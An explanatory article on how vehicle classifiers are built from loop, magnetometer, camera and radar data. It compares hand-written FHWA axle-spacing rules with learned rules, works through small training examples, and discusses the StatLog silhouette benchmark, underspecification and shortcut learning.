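# How Classifiers Learn to Tell Vehicles Apart from Sensor Data, and Why Their Rules Differ from Ours

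## Sensors, features, labels and two ways to get a decision rule

Vehicle classification is sorting vehicles into types, such as car, bus or five-axle truck, from sensor readings. Highway agencies use it to count traffic and estimate the load on a pavement, and armed forces use it to recognise vehicles in radar images. The program that does the sorting is called a classifier. Engineers can write its sorting rule themselves or let a training procedure infer the rule from examples. An inferred rule may have little to do with the traits people use to tell a truck from a car.

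### From a passing car to a row of numbers

An inductive loop is a few turns of insulated wire in a slot in the pavement, often laid out as a 6-by-6-foot square. A roadside electronics unit sends an alternating current through the wire, and the current creates a magnetic field above the road. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006), when a car drives over the loop, this field induces eddy currents (small circulating currents) in the car's metal, and the eddy currents produce a second field that opposes the first. This lowers the loop's inductance, which is the amount of magnetic flux it produces per unit of current. The iron in the engine raises the inductance, but by less.

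One sample loop in the handbook has an inductance of 94 microhenrys with its cable. If our car brings that down to 92, the relative change is (94 − 92) / 94, or about 2.1 percent. An electronics unit that records the change many times a second yields a curve that leaves zero when the front of the car arrives and comes back to zero when the rear has gone. The curve is the car's signature, the whole trace that it leaves in the sensor. (Ordinary traffic-signal equipment discards the curve and passes on only an on-off pulse.)

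A second loop farther along the lane makes it possible to calculate the car's speed. If the second loop starts 16 feet after the start of the first and the car reaches it 0.18 seconds later, the car is traveling at about 88 feet per second, or 60 miles per hour. If the first loop registered the car for 0.25 seconds, the car moved 22 feet in that time. Subtracting the loop's 6-foot length gives a car length of about 16 feet.

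The program now has a peak change of 2.1 percent, a duration of 0.25 seconds and a length of 16 feet. Each of these is a feature, a number that someone chose to compute from the reading and give to the classifier. A person watching a video of the same lane adds the word "car", which is the label. The vehicle's features and label form one row of data, with the label at the end.

A few thousand such rows make a data set, which the classifier's builder splits into a training set and a test set. The builder uses the training set to fit the decision rule, which is the function that maps features to a class, and then measures the rule's accuracy on the test set, which was not used for fitting. Accuracy is the share of test vehicles for which the rule's output matches the label, so if the person watching the video mislabels a vehicle, a correct output counts as an error.

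An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the score a rule could reach with no information from the sensor. With four equally common classes, guessing is right about 25 percent of the time. On a road where 80 percent of vehicles are cars, a rule that always answers "car" is right 80 percent of the time.

### What each sensor measures

A loop responds to a conducting surface at a certain height above the road, and to very little else about a vehicle. The Federal Highway Administration's handbook models the undercarriage as a flat metal plate and gives a formula in which sensitivity falls with the square of the plate's distance from the wire, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the signal, other things equal. This is why high-bed trucks are hard to detect, and why a low car can produce a higher peak than a truck many times its weight. The handbook also describes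 a test in which a foot of wire, bent into a circle, is swept over the loop. The loop detects nothing while the ends of the wire are apart, but registers a vehicle when they touch and current can flow around the circle. Mass has no effect on the signal, and colour, cargo, cab shape and the number of tyres matter only where they go along with a different underside.

The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) accordingly lists the inability to detect a large variety of vehicle classes as a weakness of loops, though it notes that some types, such as dual loops, can provide classification data. The guide covers equipment already at traffic signals, however, and a loop's full curve contains more information than a pulse.

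A magnetometer is a passive sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which iron and steel distort because the field lines pass through them more easily than through air. A vehicle concentrates the field lines as it moves, so a sensor in the pavement registers a local increase on the order of 20 percent when the vehicle passes above. The reading depends on where the steel is, and aluminium and plastic panels contribute almost nothing. The position of a vehicle's edge is uncertain by about 1.5 feet either way, according to the Federal Highway Administration's handbook.

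Microphones record changes in air pressure, which near a road come from engines, exhausts, tyres and wind. Ground-vibration sensors (geophones or seismometers) record how the soil moves as wheels or tracks press on it. Both kinds of reading give some information about how a vehicle runs but almost none about how it looks. A truck produces very different traces when idling and when moving at speed, and the soil between the vehicle and the sensor alters the vibration.

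A camera records the light that surfaces reflect. It is the only one of these sensors that registers colour, windows and lettering, and its data is the closest to what a human observer sees. It does not measure weight, it cannot record the far side of a vehicle or anything hidden behind an obstacle, and an ordinary camera needs light.

An imaging radar, usually on an aircraft or satellite, transmits microwaves and builds a picture from the strength and timing of the echoes. It works at night and through cloud. Metal corners that send the wave straight back appear as bright points, while a smooth flat panel that deflects the wave elsewhere can look almost black. A tank therefore looks like a cluster of bright spots beside a dark shadow. The image doesn't show paint or markings. The ground around the vehicle also appears in the image, and radar engineers call its echoes clutter.

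### A rule that people wrote

A designer rule is a decision rule that people write down before any vehicle arrives. The best-known one for road traffic in the United States is based on the 13 vehicle classes of the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which date from the mid-1980s. The classes were a compromise between pavement designers' need for information about loads, safety specialists' need for information about trailers, and the limits of the equipment of the time. That equipment, mostly rubber tubes across the road, could detect axles and measure the distance between them. The table condenses the current definitions in the FHWA's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022).

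| Class | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| 1 | Motorcycles |
| 2 | Passenger cars, with or without a light trailer |
| 3 | Other two-axle, four-tyre vehicles: pickups, vans, ambulances |
| 4 | Buses with two axles and six tyres, or with three or more axles |
| 5 | Single-unit trucks with two axles and six tyres |
| 6 | Single-unit trucks with three axles |
| 7 | Single-unit trucks with four or more axles |
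| 8 | Trucks with one trailer, four or fewer axles |
| 9 | Trucks with one trailer, five axles |
| 10 | Trucks with one trailer, six or more axles |
| 11 | Trucks with two or more trailers, five or fewer axles |
| 12 | Trucks with two or more trailers, six axles |
| 13 | Trucks with two or more trailers, seven or more axles |

These definitions are meant for people classifying vehicles by sight. A roadside machine needs numbers, and the Federal Highway Administration describes the system as relying mainly on axle spacing. John Wyman of the Maine Department of Transportation first translated the definitions into axle spacings, in a version known as Scheme F, which states and manufacturers have since revised many times. The Federal Highway Administration endorses no single version, because axle spacings for the same type of vehicle differ from state to state.

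One carefully documented version comes from the Long-Term Pavement Performance programme, a national study of how roads wear. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Refinement, and Applicability of Long-Term Pavement Performance Vehicle Classification Rules* (2014) evaluates and refines it. The rule set is for weigh-in-motion stations, which weigh each axle as it passes, and uses the number of axles, the gaps between them, the weight on the front axle and the total weight. Its entries for five-axle vehicles follow, with gaps in feet, rounded to the nearest tenth, and total weight in pounds.

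| Class | Configuration | Gap 1–2 | Gap 2–3 | Gap 3–4 | Gap 4–5 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pickup or van, three-axle trailer | 10.1 to 23.1 | 6 to 25 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 | under 12,000 |
| 5 | Two-axle truck, three-axle trailer | 6 to 23.1 | 6.3 to 35 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 12 | 12,000 to 19,990 |
| 7 | Single-unit truck | 6 to 23.1 | 2.5 to 6.3 | 2.5 to 6.3 | 2.5 to 15 | over 20,000 |
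| 9 | Three-axle tractor, two-axle semitrailer | 6 to 30 | 2.5 to 6.3 | 6.3 to 65 | 2.5 to 12 | over 20,000 |
| 9 | Three-axle truck, two-axle full trailer | 6 to 30 | 2.5 to 6.3 | 6.3 to 50 | 12 to 27 | over 20,000 |
| 9 | Two-axle tractor, three-axle semitrailer | 6 to 30 | 16 to 45 | 2.5 to 6.3 | 2.5 to 6.3 | over 20,000 |
| 11 | Tractor, semitrailer and full trailer | 6 to 30 | 11 to 26 | 6 to 20 | 11 to 26 | over 20,000 |

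(The rule set departs from the official definitions in leaving a light two-axle truck in Class 5 when it pulls a trailer.)

For example, a truck passes a sensor at 88 feet per second. Its second axle hits the sensor 0.193 seconds after the first, and the next three follow at intervals of 0.049, 0.375 and 0.047 seconds. Multiplying these times by the speed gives gaps between the axles of 17.0, 4.3, 33.0 and 4.1 feet. The station weighs the truck at 68,000 pounds, with 11,000 on the front axle.

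The first gap fits every row. The second, at 4.3 feet, is too short for the pickup, the two-axle truck with a trailer, the two-axle tractor and the double-trailer combination, which leaves three rows. The third, at 33 feet, is too long for the single-unit truck, whose rear axles all sit close together. The last gap is too short for the full trailer, which needs at least 12 feet between its axles. Only the three-axle tractor with a two-axle semitrailer remains. The truck is heavy enough for that row, and its front axle meets the separate 5,000-pound minimum, so the truck belongs to Class 9. Readers can check each step against the table.

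The same openness makes the weak points easy to find. For two-axle vehicles under 8,000 pounds, the rule set separates cars from pickups at an axle spacing of 10.1 feet, so a long sedan with axles 10.5 feet apart counts as a pickup. The Federal Highway Administration acknowledges that automatic classifiers have trouble telling these two classes apart and allows agencies to merge them.

A deeper problem is that the sensors don't count tyres. A pickup with two rear tyres belongs to Class 3 and a near-identical one with four belongs to Class 5, but both can have the same axle spacing and, when empty, the same weight. If both have a spacing of 13.3 feet and the rule uses spacing alone, a border at 13.0 feet puts both in Class 5 and a border at 13.4 feet puts both in Class 3, so one is misclassified either way. The Federal Highway Administration's evaluation rates the rule set as excellent overall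 at 18 test sites. It reports few errors between passenger vehicles with trailers and real trucks, and attributes most of them to the uncounted tyres. It recommends leaving the borders where they are because moving them would probably create as many errors as it removed. It also finds that no combination of spacings and weights consistently separates buses pulling trailers from other vehicles.

The borders between classes also depend on the equipment. Under one California table that uses only axle spacing, a two-axle truck with its axles 13.5 feet apart falls in Class 3. Under the state's table for weigh-in-motion stations, the same truck falls in Class 5 if it weighs 8,000 pounds or more.

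### A rule that nobody wrote

To get a learned rule, people supply labelled examples instead of a table. They still choose the sensor, the roads to record, the features to compute, who assigns the labels, and the general form of the rule. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers in the rule to make its answers agree with the labels as closely as it can.

If such a procedure is given only axle gaps and weights, the result may resemble the table above with slightly different boundaries between classes, and an engineer could read and recognise it. The difference grows when the features describe the curve from a loop, or when the input is a whole radar image, because no one has a ready-made table for those.

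The same two pickups could also be driven over a loop and labelled by a person who counts their rear tyres on video. The loop does not register tyres. If a learned rule still puts most such trucks in the right class, it must be using something else in the curve that tends to accompany double rear tyres, perhaps a higher frame or a longer body. Training can therefore produce a rule that matches the person's labels without using the trait the person used.

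A cue is anything in the data that helps to predict the label, and it need not be a property of the vehicle. The Federal Highway Administration gives an example, though not in a discussion of learned rules. Some trucks have axles that the driver can lift when the truck is empty, and only axles on the road count towards the class. On a road where trucks go out loaded and come back empty, the same truck can therefore be in a different class in each direction. A training procedure given examples only from that road, with direction of travel as a feature, could use direction to predict the class. Its rule would do well on test vehicles from the same road but fail on a road where the loaded trucks went the other way.

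The frame of a truck is a real pattern, meaning that the vehicle itself produces the cue and the cue still predicts the class at another place, on another day and with other equipment. The direction of travel is an artifact, a cue that works only because of how someone collected the data. Both raise accuracy on the test set, so you cannot tell from that accuracy which kind of cue a rule has learned.

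## How a decision rule is inferred from labelled vehicles

A training procedure picks a decision rule from a family of candidates that people fix beforehand. A very simple family might contain all rules that output "truck" when a vehicle's length is above a cut-off, with one rule for each possible cut-off. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes machine learning in general as selection of this kind. The procedure measures how well each candidate predicts the labels of some examples, which gives an estimate of how well it would do on new ones.

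### The loss and its minimum

Let x stand for a vehicle's features and y for its label, with 0 for a car and 1 for a truck. A candidate rule f turns x into an output. The symbol φ stands for the rule's parameters, the adjustable numbers such as the cut-off, so a change in φ replaces one member of the family with another. A loss L is a number that is small when the output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, define the empirical risk, or training loss, as the average loss over the n examples in the training set:

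$$R_{\text{emp}}(f_\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Training is a numerical search for the φ that minimises this average. This is true of both a rule with one cut-off and a neural network with millions of parameters. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats supervised deep learning as minimising empirical risk over a set of networks.

The formula contains features and labels but no definition of a truck, and no term for wheels, cargo or height. Its only connection to trucks is that a person labelled them 1. If someone relabelled the same vehicles by whether they passed before or after noon, the same procedure would return the member of the family that best predicts the time of day.

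The obvious loss is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the average equal to the error rate. It is awkward to minimise, because a small change in a cut-off usually leaves the number of errors the same and so gives no hint about which way to move. Most procedures therefore use a smooth loss. If the output g(x) is a probability between 0 and 1 that the vehicle is a truck, a common choice is the cross-entropy:

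$$L = -\big[\,y\log g(x) + (1-y)\log(1-g(x))\,\big]$$

For a truck, y is 1 and only the first half remains. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.1 gives 2.303, so a confident mistake raises the average loss far more than an unsure one.

A smooth loss has a slope, or gradient, with respect to every parameter. Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters and repeatedly moves them a little way downhill:

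$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - \lambda\,\nabla_\phi R_{\text{emp}}(f_{\phi^t})$$

The number λ is the step size, also known as the learning rate.

The rule also depends on the mix of vehicles in the training set. Duarte and colleagues show that the ideal minimiser of the cross-entropy is the probability that a vehicle with features x is a truck, given the share of trucks among the training examples. Suppose half the training vehicles are trucks and the output for some vehicle is 0.7. Its features are then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as common among trucks as among cars. On a road where only one vehicle in ten is a truck, the correct probability for the same features is about 0.21, so the vehicle is probably a car. Engineers who know both shares can correct the output with Bayes' theorem. Otherwise, the rule treats trucks as being as common on the road as they were in the examples collected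 for training.

### Six vehicles

An invented data set, small enough to work through by hand, records each vehicle's length and the peak of its loop signal. The trucks have the lower peaks because their undersides are higher.

| Vehicle | Label | Length (m) | Peak (%) | Standardised length | Standardised peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | car | 4.2 | 0.9 | −0.98 | 0.95 |
| B | car | 4.6 | 1.0 | −0.74 | 1.33 |
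| C | car | 5.0 | 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.57 |
| D | truck | 5.2 | 0.3 | −0.38 | −1.33 |
| E | truck | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.57 |
| F | truck | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1.90 | −0.95 |

The simplest family for these data is the decision tree with a single split, which compares one feature with one cut-off. A program can try every cut-off halfway between two neighbouring values, which gives five for length and five for peak. Eight of the ten misclassify at least one vehicle. The other two, a length of 5.1 metres and a peak of 0.65, make no errors.

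Suppose a seventh vehicle, G, is 7.0 metres long with a peak of 0.9, as a stretched limousine might be. The cut on length classifies G as a truck, but the cut on peak classifies it as a car. Both rules have a training error of zero, so the six examples give no reason to prefer either. A program that keeps the first perfect cut it finds will use whichever feature comes first in the file.

Logistic regression uses both features at once. Its output is

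$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + b$$

where z₁ and z₂ are the standardised length and peak, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. To standardise a feature, one subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The averages here are 5.83 metres and 0.65 percent, and the standard deviations are 1.67 and 0.26.

Training starts with both weights and the constant at zero, so every output is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.693. For this loss the gradient with respect to a weight is the average, over all vehicles, of (output − label) × feature. The first factor is 0.5 for each car and −0.5 for each truck. The standardised lengths of the cars add up to −2.22 and those of the trucks to 2.22, so the gradient for length is

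$$\frac{0.5\times(-2.22) - 0.5\times 2.22}{6} = -0.37$$

The peaks add up to 2.85 for the cars and −2.85 for the trucks, which gives a gradient of +0.475. One step of size 1 subtracts these gradients, so the weights become +0.37 on length and −0.475 on peak. The constant stays at zero because there are as many cars as trucks.

After this single step, the rule classifies all six vehicles correctly and the average loss falls to 0.402. For G, the sum s is 0.37 × 0.70 − 0.475 × 0.95, or about −0.19, which gives a 45 percent probability of a truck. The rule therefore classifies G as a car, although G is as long as truck E and two metres longer than any car in the training set.

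Further training steps do not reverse this. Once a straight line separates the classes, larger weights always reduce the loss a little more, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that this direction very slowly approaches that of the maximum-margin line, the border farthest from the nearest examples on either side. For the six vehicles, that line runs midway between car C and the line through trucks D and E. At a length of 7.0 metres, it lies at a peak of 0.76, so G, with a peak of 0.9, is again classified as a car.

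However, the answer depends on the standardising. With plain metres and percentages, the maximum-margin line lies at a peak of 1.31 for a 7.0-metre vehicle, and the rule classifies G as a truck. In those units, one metre counts as much distance as one percentage point, which is more than the range of peaks in the table.

### Borders of different shapes

A larger decision tree repeats the single split. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, describe the method as dividing the feature space into boxes and checking whether splitting each box further would help. Each split usually involves one feature, so the sides of the boxes run parallel to the axes, and a tree can only approximate a slanting border with a staircase. Changing metres to feet does not affect the tree, because its splits depend only on the order of the values. Adding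 a ratio of two features can make a large difference, because a single split on the ratio replaces many steps of the staircase.

The nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to fit. It stores the training set and gives each new vehicle the label of the closest stored example, or the most common label among the closest few. Its border consists of straight pieces, each halfway between two stored examples of different classes. With the features in metres and percentages, the closest example to G is truck E, at a distance of 0.4. With standardised features, it is car C, at 1.26 against 1.52 for E. Michie and colleagues call proper scaling a major difficulty of the method and add that irrelevant features always cause it trouble, however large the data set.

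A quadratic discriminant rests on an assumption about how each class is spread out. The procedure treats the features of a class as a bell-shaped (normal) cloud, and estimates its centre μ and its covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the features vary and how far they vary together. The score of class k is then

$$\log \pi_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

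where π is the share of the class in the training set, and the class with the highest score wins. The last term measures the distance from the centre in units of that class's own spread. The border between two such clouds can be an ellipse or another curve, so one class may partly surround the other.

The lengths of the three cars have a standard deviation of only 0.4 metres, and G is six standard deviations longer than their average. G's peak is five standard deviations above the average for trucks. When the calculation accounts for how the two features vary together, G's distance is 6.9 from the cars and 5.7 from the trucks. G resembles neither class, but the rule has to output one of them, and it outputs "truck".

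A linear discriminant makes the same calculation with one covariance matrix for all classes, which makes the border straight. The shared standard deviation for length is 1.37 metres, much larger than the cars' own, so G's length is no longer strong evidence against its being a car, and the linear discriminant classifies it as one.

A neural network is built from many small units, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that logistic regression corresponds to a network with only one. Larger networks put layers of units, or nodes, between the input and the output. A typical node computes

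$$h = \max(0,\; u_1 z_1 + u_2 z_2 + c)$$

and passes h on to the next layer. Each node adds a possible bend to the border, and enough of them together can enclose groups of almost any shape.

The weights inside the node, u₁ and u₂, are also parameters, so training adjusts them. For one vehicle, when h is above zero, the slope of the loss with respect to u₁ is (output − label) × v × z₁, where v is the weight that connects the node to the output. The error at the output therefore determines how the node's own calculation changes.

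This matters most when the input is a raw signature. Suppose the network receives the loop curve as samples such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. A node with a weight of −1 on the second sample and +1 on the third outputs 0.4, which is how steeply the curve rises between them. If steepness helps to separate cars from trucks, gradient descent can arrive at such weights even if no one chose steepness as a feature. Nodes in later layers combine these numbers into others that engineers may have no name for. Michie and colleagues noted in 1994 that neural networks have no built-in way to make what they have learned clear to the user.

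All the fully specified rules in this example classify the six training vehicles correctly, and they split almost evenly on the seventh.

| Rule | Class for G (7.0 m, 0.9%) |
|---|---|
| Tree, cut at length 5.1 m | truck |
| Tree, cut at peak 0.65% | car |
| Logistic regression after one step, standardised features | car |
| Maximum-margin line, standardised features | car |
| Maximum-margin line, metres and percentages | truck |
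| Nearest neighbour, standardised features | car |
| Nearest neighbour, metres and percentages | truck |
| Linear discriminant | car |
| Quadratic discriminant | truck |

Six examples are far too few, because a rule can fit them by luck. Seldin compares this to a coach who picks an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will almost certainly hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a random yes-or-no feature unrelated to vehicles has a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating three cars from three trucks. With a hundred such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 96 percent. Lucky rules become rarer with more examples and more common with a richer family of rules.

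### Four model vehicles on a light table

These methods can be compared on hundreds of examples using a data set from the Turing Institute in Glasgow. J. P. Siebert gathered it in 1986 and 1987 to find out whether an object can be recognised from measurements of its outline. According to the institute's documentation, *Vehicle silhouette dataset*, he used four Corgi model vehicles: a double-decker bus, a Chevrolet van, a Saab 9000 and an Opel Manta 400. The bus, the van and either car were expected to be easy to tell apart, and the two cars to be harder.

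The models were matte black and stood on a light table, with a camera looking down at them from 34.2 degrees above the horizontal. Siebert turned each model through a full circle in 60 equal steps of 6 degrees, twice at this camera angle and once each at 30.8 and 37.5 degrees. That would make 960 pictures, but at the steepest angle the van did not always fit in the frame, and 946 remained. The University of Strathclyde kept 100 of them back for validation, which left 846 for release. (The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Vehicle Silhouettes)*, the page from which most people now download the data, still gives the number as 946.)

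Software reduced each picture to a plain silhouette and computed 18 features from it. Compactness, for example, is the perimeter squared, divided by the area. A square has a compactness of 16 and a rectangle four times as long as it is wide has 25, whatever their size. The hollows ratio is the share of the surrounding polygon that the silhouette leaves empty. Other features describe how the area is distributed around the longest axis, including its variance and its skewness, or lopsidedness. None of the 18 is a count of wheels or windows. The features are independent of scale, so a rule cannot use size to distinguish the bus.

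Siebert's program built a decision tree from these features and the names of the vehicles. According to the documentation, it could tell model cars, vans and buses apart from any direction, as long as the camera's height stayed within narrow limits. The investigators found that the vehicles' orientation had heavily influenced the trees' structure, and that the trees grouped similar views into single decisions.

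Orientation was neither a label nor a feature, but it affects all 18 features. A long vehicle has a short outline when seen from the front, and its compactness may then be closer to that of another vehicle seen from the front than to its own in profile. An early split on such a feature would separate end-on views from side views, and later splits would separate the vehicles within each group. This is a plausible explanation of the trees' structure, but the documentation describes the trees in one sentence and prints none of them, so readers cannot judge how strongly orientation influenced them.

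A person writing a rule by hand for the same task would probably have started with features of the vehicles, such as the bus's tall body or the slope of the van's bonnet. The training procedure was only reducing the loss, and sorting by viewpoint was a useful intermediate step. Viewpoint alone does not identify the vehicle on the table, but it changes how the other measurements should be interpreted.

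### The same silhouettes and 23 methods

StatLog, a European research project of the early 1990s, tested about 20 classification methods on about 20 data sets, including the silhouettes. The testers divided the 846 silhouettes into nine parts, trained each method on eight of them, measured its errors on the ninth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. The table gives about half of the results that Michie and colleagues report.

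| Method | Kind of rule | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant | one normal cloud per class, each with its own spread | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| DIPOL92 | several straight borders combined | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| Kernel density method | local density of training examples | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Logistic discriminant | straight borders | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Backprop | neural network with five hidden nodes | 16.8% | 20.7% |
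| Linear discriminant | straight borders | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| CART | decision tree | 28.4% | 23.5% |
| C4.5 | decision tree | 6.5% | 26.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | closest stored examples | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Radial basis functions | neural network based on distances | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| CN2 | list of if-then rules | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| Naive Bayes | features treated as independent | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| Always the same class | none | 75.0% | 75.0% |

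The other 11 methods had test errors between 21.7 and 50.5 percent.

The training errors are a poor guide to the test errors. Nearest neighbour makes no mistakes on the training set, since every stored example is its own closest neighbour, but it misclassifies more than a quarter of the test silhouettes. CN2's error rate rises from 1.8 percent on the training set to 31.4 percent on the test set. The linear discriminant's error rate hardly changes, because its boundaries are too rigid to fit individual examples.

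Michie and colleagues attribute the success of the quadratic discriminant to the effect of the viewing angle. They expect a model's features to rise and fall roughly like sine waves as it turns, and after a full turn the features return to their starting values. Each vehicle therefore traces a closed loop through the space of features, and flat borders are poor at separating loops that pass around each other. Curved borders do better but require estimating more numbers. With 18 features and four classes, the quadratic discriminant needs 684 for its covariance matrices alone, estimated from about 750 silhouettes at a time.

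Nearest neighbour did badly here, although it was the best or second-best method on several of the project's other image data sets. The features in those data sets were similar quantities, such as the brightness of neighbouring pixels. The vehicle features include compactness and skewness, which measure different things, and it is not clear what difference in one should count as equal to a given difference in the other. Naive Bayes failed because it treats each of the 18 features as separate evidence, although many of them measure nearly the same thing.

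Michie and colleagues find little support for Siebert's report that his trees compared favourably with nearest neighbour. Of the seven tree-building programs in their table, three did better than nearest neighbour and four did worse.

Much of the difficulty probably lay with the two cars. They account for about half of the silhouettes, so a rule that always recognised the bus and the van but guessed at random between the Saab and the Opel would have an error of about 25 percent. CART, the best of the trees, did only slightly better, at 23.5 percent. The published totals do not show which vehicles each method confused, but according to the book, the kernel method failed to learn the difference between the cars.

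Small gaps in the table could be due to chance. *Statlog Datasets*, Nicolaus Copernicus University's collection of results on these and other data, cautions that StatLog's figures are single numbers without standard deviations. An error of 15 percent on 846 independent silhouettes would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the top two methods differ by one silhouette. The gap of more than 12 points between the quadratic discriminant and nearest neighbour is too large for chance to explain.

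The results also depend on the skill of the people running the methods. Someone had to choose the neural network's number of hidden nodes and its training time, and the network took about four hours to train in each of the nine rounds, compared with about four minutes for the quadratic discriminant. Michie and colleagues had expected the network to do well on data of this kind, and they acknowledge that poor tuning may have held some methods back. The 20.7 percent error rate comes from one small network from the early 1990s, so it shouldn't be used to judge what networks can do with silhouettes today.

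Researchers still use the silhouettes as test data. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026), for instance, uses them to evaluate a method that groups examples without seeing their labels. But each class consists of a single toy. For nearly every test silhouette, the training set contained the same toy turned by only a few degrees, so an error of 15 percent measures how well a rule recognises those four objects from slightly different angles and doesn't estimate its error on a different Saab.

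## Why training settles on one rule when many fit

More examples would probably have settled the tie between the cut on length and the cut on peak, which gave different answers for vehicle G. But some ties remain however many examples are added. Suppose that on the recorded roads the distance between a vehicle's axles is always 0.6 times its length. A cut at a length of 5.1 metres and a cut at an axle distance of 3.06 metres then give the same answer for every vehicle in the training and test sets. On another road, a truck with a long overhang might be 7.0 metres long with axles only 3.0 metres apart. The length rule would classify it as a truck, and the axle rule would classify it as a car.

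In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the data, the family of rules and the training procedure) underspecified if it can return many different rules that score about equally well on held-back data from the same source. Which rule it returns then depends on something other than test accuracy, which may be as arbitrary as the random numbers that training starts from.

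### Fifty networks with the same score

To demonstrate this, D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classification network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things such as the starting weights. The researchers tested all 50 networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on copies with heavy artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in more varied settings and positions.

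| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the damaged copies. On ObjectNet the networks' accuracy varied little, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51 percent of the photographs, compared with about 25 percent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of these disagreements were between two wrong answers, since accuracy on ObjectNet was so low. A larger network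 with extra pretraining reached 86.2 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, but its runs still differed much more on damaged ones.

In another of their experiments, ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their last stage of training. Performance varied more between networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. An engineer who moves a vehicle classifier to loops with a different electronics unit could face the same problem, because the old data would not show which of several equally good rules will keep working.

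Linear rules also have this problem when features are correlated, as length and axle distance are above. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear rules to predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of variants that nearly always occur together. The rules performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on data from people outside that population. The rank correlation between their performance on the two datasets was only 0.135.

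### When the background predicts better than the vehicle

In underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well. In other cases, a misleading cue predicts the training labels better than a cue from the vehicle itself. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of trucks and cars, with most trucks photographed at a gravel depot and most cars in a paved car park. The height of the vehicle's body indicates the right class 90 percent of the time, while the background, gravel or asphalt, does so 95 percent of the time. Within each class the two cues are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

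The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds that each cue is right:

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

Logistic regression would learn weights of about this size from enough examples. When both cues indicate a truck, the sum is 5.14, which gives a 99.4 percent probability of a truck. When the height indicates a truck but the asphalt background indicates a car, the background outweighs the height by about 0.75, and the rule outputs "car", with a 68 percent probability of a car. The background therefore decides every conflict, and the height only changes the predicted probability.

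| Vehicle cue | Background cue | Output | Share in training conditions | Share where the background carries no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| wrong | right | right | 9.5% | 5% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4.5% | 45% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

Adding the first two rows gives the rule's accuracy, which is 95 percent in training conditions and 50 percent where cars and trucks stand on gravel and asphalt equally often. The second figure is no better than guessing, although a rule using height alone would still be right 90 percent of the time. When the cues agree, the rule still outputs a probability of 99.4 percent under the new conditions, but it is right in only 90 percent of those cases.

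A test set drawn at random from the same collection contains the same gravel and asphalt in the same proportions. Out of 1,000 test photographs, the combined rule gets about 950 right and a rule that uses only the height gets about 900, so the test ranks the rule that will fail above the one that will keep working. Increasing the test set from 1,000 photographs to 100,000 reduces the standard error from 0.7 to 0.07 percentage points, but the result is still the accuracy at those two sites. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore prioritizes accuracy on images whose cues conflict. In this example, 14 percent of the test photographs contain a conflict, but finding them requires labelling the backgrounds as well.

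D'Amour and colleagues call such a failure structural, because any rule with the best possible accuracy on the training data must use the misleading cue. Retraining with a new seed would reproduce the defect. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The vehicle example would become underspecified if the height were also right 95 percent of the time, because each cue alone would then score 95 percent, and so would the two combined. On new ground, the learned rule might score anything from 50 to 95 percent.

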